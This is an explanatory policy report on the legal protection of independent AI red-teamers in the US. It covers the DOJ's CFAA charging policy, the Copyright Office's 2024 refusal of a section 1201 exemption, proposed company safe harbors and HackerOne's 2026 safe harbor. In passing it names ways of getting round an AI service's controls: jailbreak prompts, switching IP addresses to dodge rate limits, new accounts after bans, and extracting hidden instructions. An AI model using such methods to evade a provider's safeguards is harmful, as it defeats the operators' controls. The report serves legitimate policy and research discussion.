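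The point about cost has some merit. The US Chamber of Commerce told the NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a small company may not have. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing an AI system. Both can be right, since the largest developers spend far more on a model than a start-up spends adapting one. Goodman suggests ways to reduce the burden, such as sharing standards between industries and building on companies' internal assessments.

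Omaar's claim that voluntary frameworks are also more effective is harder to accept without evidence. A company that volunteers can choose easy tests or stop when the results become embarrassing. Goodman cites legal scholars who argue that voluntary cybersecurity standards gave companies too little reason to comply, and recommends that the government make some AI accountability measures compulsory. But the NTIA's own position had a weakness, because it wanted to require audits before the auditing profession had agreed on how to do them. The NTIA replied that requiring audits would help the profession mature and that agencies could phase in the requirements.

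Omaar's objection hardly applies to bounties, because a company can start one voluntarily, choose its budget and pay only for results. But for the same reasons, bounties can't do what the NTIA wanted compulsory audits to do, which was to check companies that would rather not be examined.

### After the change of administration

The recommendations had no legal force, and the NTIA set no budgets or deadlines for most of them. It described the work as "a natural follow-on" to Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation didn't cancel the recommendations, but it removed the policy they were meant to build on. For instance, the guidance on audits was to include work that the order had assigned to NIST.

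Some federal testing continued in a different form. The NTIA had asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The following month, the new administration's AI Action Plan called for more work on evaluating AI systems and for a hackathon in which academics would test them for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, similar to the competitions the NTIA had wanted to support. The plan did not include compulsory audits of high-risk systems, so on this federal policy moved towards Omaar's view.

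Bounties did not become a settled part of federal guidance either, as HackerOne's January 2026 request to NIST shows.

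## Are outside testers of AI systems legally protected?

Outside testers of AI systems are only partly protected by law in the United States. People who look for security holes in good faith have some protection against prosecution and copyright claims, but people who test AI systems for bias or other harmful outputs have less. HackerOne and others have tried to close that gap since late 2023. They have obtained a helpful interpretation of copyright law but no new legal protection, so testers still depend mostly on promises from the companies whose systems they test.

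### Three risks in one test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lender's chatbot gives Black applicants worse answers than white ones. The researcher opens an account and, in violation of the lender's terms of service, sends thousands of nearly identical questions, some worded to get past the chatbot's safeguards.

The lender might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which prohibits using a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised. Many violations are also crimes, but in May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines this as accessing a computer solely for good-faith "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The policy would apply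 if the researcher were checking whether the chatbot leaked other customers' loan applications, and took care to avoid harm. It may not apply to the test for bias, because unequal answers are not obviously a security flaw.

Another part of the policy narrows this gap. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department said it would not prosecute most cases in which someone had only gone beyond what a contract allowed. That could well help a researcher who used their own login and broke only the terms of service. However, the policy does not affect civil cases, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so the lender could still sue.

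The second risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as passwords and encryption, that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Copyright owners can sue, and wilful violations for financial gain can be crimes. Security researchers have had an exemption since 2015, as Ilona Cohen of HackerOne recounts in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, but it is not clear that the exemption covers tests for bias.

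Finally, the lender can close the researcher's account without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly banned Southen and kept the subscription fees. A ban can also interrupt other work that the researcher does through the same account.

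### The copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. An exemption requires evidence that the prohibition will more likely than not interfere with lawful uses, according to the Federal Register (2024). In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for people studying bias in generative AI models. HackerOne supported the petition in December 2023, as did the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy.

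According to the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), HackerOne said that the security exemption might not protect people who look for bias, discrimination and other algorithmic flaws, and that AI could worsen racial discrimination in housing and lending. Supporters also wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs.

In its March 2024 reply comments, HackerOne raised the problem of AI models that run on other companies' platforms. A model's owner might run a bias bounty when the platform's owner has not agreed to any testing. The Office said HackerOne had provided no evidence on this point.

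Film, music, news and video-game groups opposed the exemption, along with the licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray copy protection and a trade group for app developers. They argued that it was too broad, since televisions and disc players now contain AI, and that its supporters had not identified the technical measures that blocked researchers. They also argued that the real obstacle was terms of service, which the Office can't override.

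The law requires the Office to consult the NTIA, which had discussed a safe harbor for researchers in its March 2024 report without recommending one. That September, in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), the NTIA supported an exemption for good-faith tests for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". It based its wording on a draft by the Hacking Policy Council, but removed a condition that testers must have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's permission. Most of this research happens without permission, so the condition would have made the exemption nearly useless.

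The NTIA also recommended that the Office, if it refused the exemption, interpret the existing security exemption as covering at least some of this research. If the Office thought section 1201 did not apply to a testing method, the NTIA wanted it to say so explicitly.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Office's advice. The Office considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. But it doubted that section 1201 prohibited the research in the first place, and so saw no need for an exemption. It considered the main methods that the supporters had described:

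| What the tester does | Copyright Office | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because the login details are valid | Agreed |
| Avoids limits on the number of prompts by waiting or switching internet addresses | Probably not circumvention, and waiting is closer to obeying the limit | Agreed |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not circumvention, because the system seems to process it like any other prompt | Circumvention if it makes the model reveal its hidden instructions |

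Breaking into the login system would be different, but the supporters did not indicate that researchers wanted to do that. The Office also declined to reinterpret the security exemption, partly because nobody had asked to change it during the formal process.

The Office found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. The supporters cited Southen's bans and a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension. In both cases the obstacle was a company's control over its own service, and Southen had finished the project using new accounts. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) pointed to an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that legal risks were discouraging independent research. The NTIA found similar statements by academics persuasive,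 but the Office gave such statements little weight without a specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201.

Such examples are hard to find because research that people never start is rarely recorded. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own evidence, which comes from researchers who decided to go ahead. But the Office was right about what caused the problems presented to it. An exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from banning Southen, and the NTIA wrote in its own draft that researchers could still be liable under the CFAA. The Office also worried that exempting some methods could imply that similar ones were illegal.

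HackerOne treated the refusal as a partial victory. Cohen writes that the decision "clearly states" that several common methods, including jailbreak prompts and new accounts after a ban, do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news". The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

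The written decision is more cautious. The Office said only that jailbreaks were unlikely to involve circumvention, based on the evidence it had, and the NTIA disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. A researcher could cite the decision in court, but a judge might read the law differently. The Office invited supporters to try again in the next round, held every three years, if they could show that section 1201 was obstructing AI research.

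### HackerOne's request to the Justice Department

HackerOne separately sought to protect AI testers from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In a letter the NTIA quotes, the Justice Department told the Copyright Office on 15 April 2024 that research into bias and other harmful AI outputs could play a "similar, critical, role" to that of security research. The next day, in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the department to extend its charging policy to good-faith red-teaming for harms unrelated to security. Under its proposal, the policy would still exclude extortion and the copying of large amounts of data.

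HackerOne also wanted government, companies and civil society to agree on what independent red-teamers should do, including how they should disclose algorithmic flaws. It wanted the legal arrangements for sharing cybersecurity information adapted so that organisations could share information about the trustworthiness of AI systems.

Nicole Argentieri, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said that independent AI red-teaming would be essential to the integrity and safety of AI systems. Rather than a change to the charging policy, she announced that the department was revising its 2017 framework for vulnerability disclosure programmes to cover reports about AI systems and problems with intellectual property law, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. HackerOne (2024) applauded the move on 7 October.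 A better framework can help companies write clear rules, and testers who follow those rules run less legal risk. But it doesn't give prosecutors guidance on how to treat someone who tests a system uninvited, which a change to the charging policy would have done.

A year later, HackerOne was less satisfied. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, its letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it said that no action had yet extended protection to broader AI research, and it asked the office to lead an effort across government to do so. Perhaps to suit the new administration, it now presented legal uncertainty as a barrier to innovation and said less about discrimination than it had in 2024.

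Neither letter cites a case in which prosecutors charged someone for good-faith testing of an AI system, so the legal risk is hard to judge, especially since the 2022 policy discourages most prosecutions based on terms-of-service violations alone. Still, the uncertainty can deter a researcher who can't afford a lawyer to assess the risk.

### The proposal for company safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to provide much of the protection themselves. In March 2024 they compared the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some companies had safe harbors, but these were mostly for traditional security research. The terms of service for popular systems prohibited jailbreaking and many other tests safety researchers might want to run.

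Researchers also had little protection if a company misjudged them. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear.

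Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA and make no claim under section 1201. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. The technical commitment matters because a company can end a research project without suing, by closing the researcher's account. The Copyright Office cited the paper on this point when it rejected the exemption.

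In return, researchers would follow much the same rules as in an ordinary bug bounty and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, using access keys that would let a company trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Alternatively, independent reviewers could help decide appeals after a suspension.

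These promises would cover civil claims. Longpre and colleagues thought protection from criminal charges might need a statute, particularly because some images and videos are illegal to generate even for a test. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the case for protecting researchers to policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They noted that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research.

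In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others called for coordinated disclosure of flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne supports that call and, on its help page *Safe Harbor*, lists the paper among the recommendations that its safe harbor for AI research follows.

### HackerOne's 2026 safe harbor

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The organisation also exempts that research from some restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if third parties bring claims over work it authorised. According to HackerOne's help page, the organisation can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

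If the lender in the earlier example adopted the safe harbor, the researcher would have much less reason to fear that the lender would sue. But adopting it does not widen the scope of a company's programme, so the researcher would still need to check that the programme included the chatbot. The safe harbor also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, so if the chatbot ran on another company's model, the lender could not promise that the model's developer wouldn't sue or cut off access. HackerOne raised a similar problem with the Copyright Office in 2024.

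The safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors either. A company's permission should make a CFAA prosecution harder, since the law depends on a lack of authorisation, but the government decides whether to charge someone. HackerOne's announcement and help page also don't mention account suspensions or appeals. Exemptions from terms of service may prevent some bans, but they fall short of the technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

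HackerOne's announcement named no organisation that had adopted the AI safe harbor, and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. New HackerOne programmes include the company's older safe harbor for security research by default, but customers must opt in to the AI safe harbor. Those that do get a badge on their programme page, which researchers can look for before they start. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their security research programmes. Neither company responded to the reporter's request for comment.

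### Objections to safe harbors

People with bad intentions could claim to be researchers. The Copyright Office said it would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for people using other companies' servers without permission. It cited the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing power that testers would use. That cost could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

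Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor would protect people based on what they did, not what they called themselves. Someone who stole data or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection and have to justify their actions in court. This is a good answer for lawsuits, but a company also has to decide whether to block an account while the prompts are still arriving, when a careful tester and an attacker may look the same. Advance approval would help with that, but it could exclude people without the right connections. Longpre and colleagues concede that it would work badly if companies accepted only a few partner organisations.

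Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies should not have sole discretion to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. HackerOne agrees. It tells organisations and researchers to try to reach agreement and otherwise to consult best practices and standards, but it does not name anyone to settle a dispute. Traditional security research has a body of accepted practice to consult. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers differed widely on whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to publish the prompts that exposed a flaw, so a company and a researcher could both appeal to best practice and still disagree.

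Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that decline to make them. In the CyberScoop article, Cohen says industry has to do the same groundwork for AI that helped persuade the Justice Department to protect security researchers in 2022. That could plausibly lead to wider protection, but it took the security community years of advocacy. Companies can also withdraw their promises. HackerOne locks the AI safe harbor once a customer enables it, but HackerOne staff can still switch it off. Research already done would stay protected, but new tests would need permission again.
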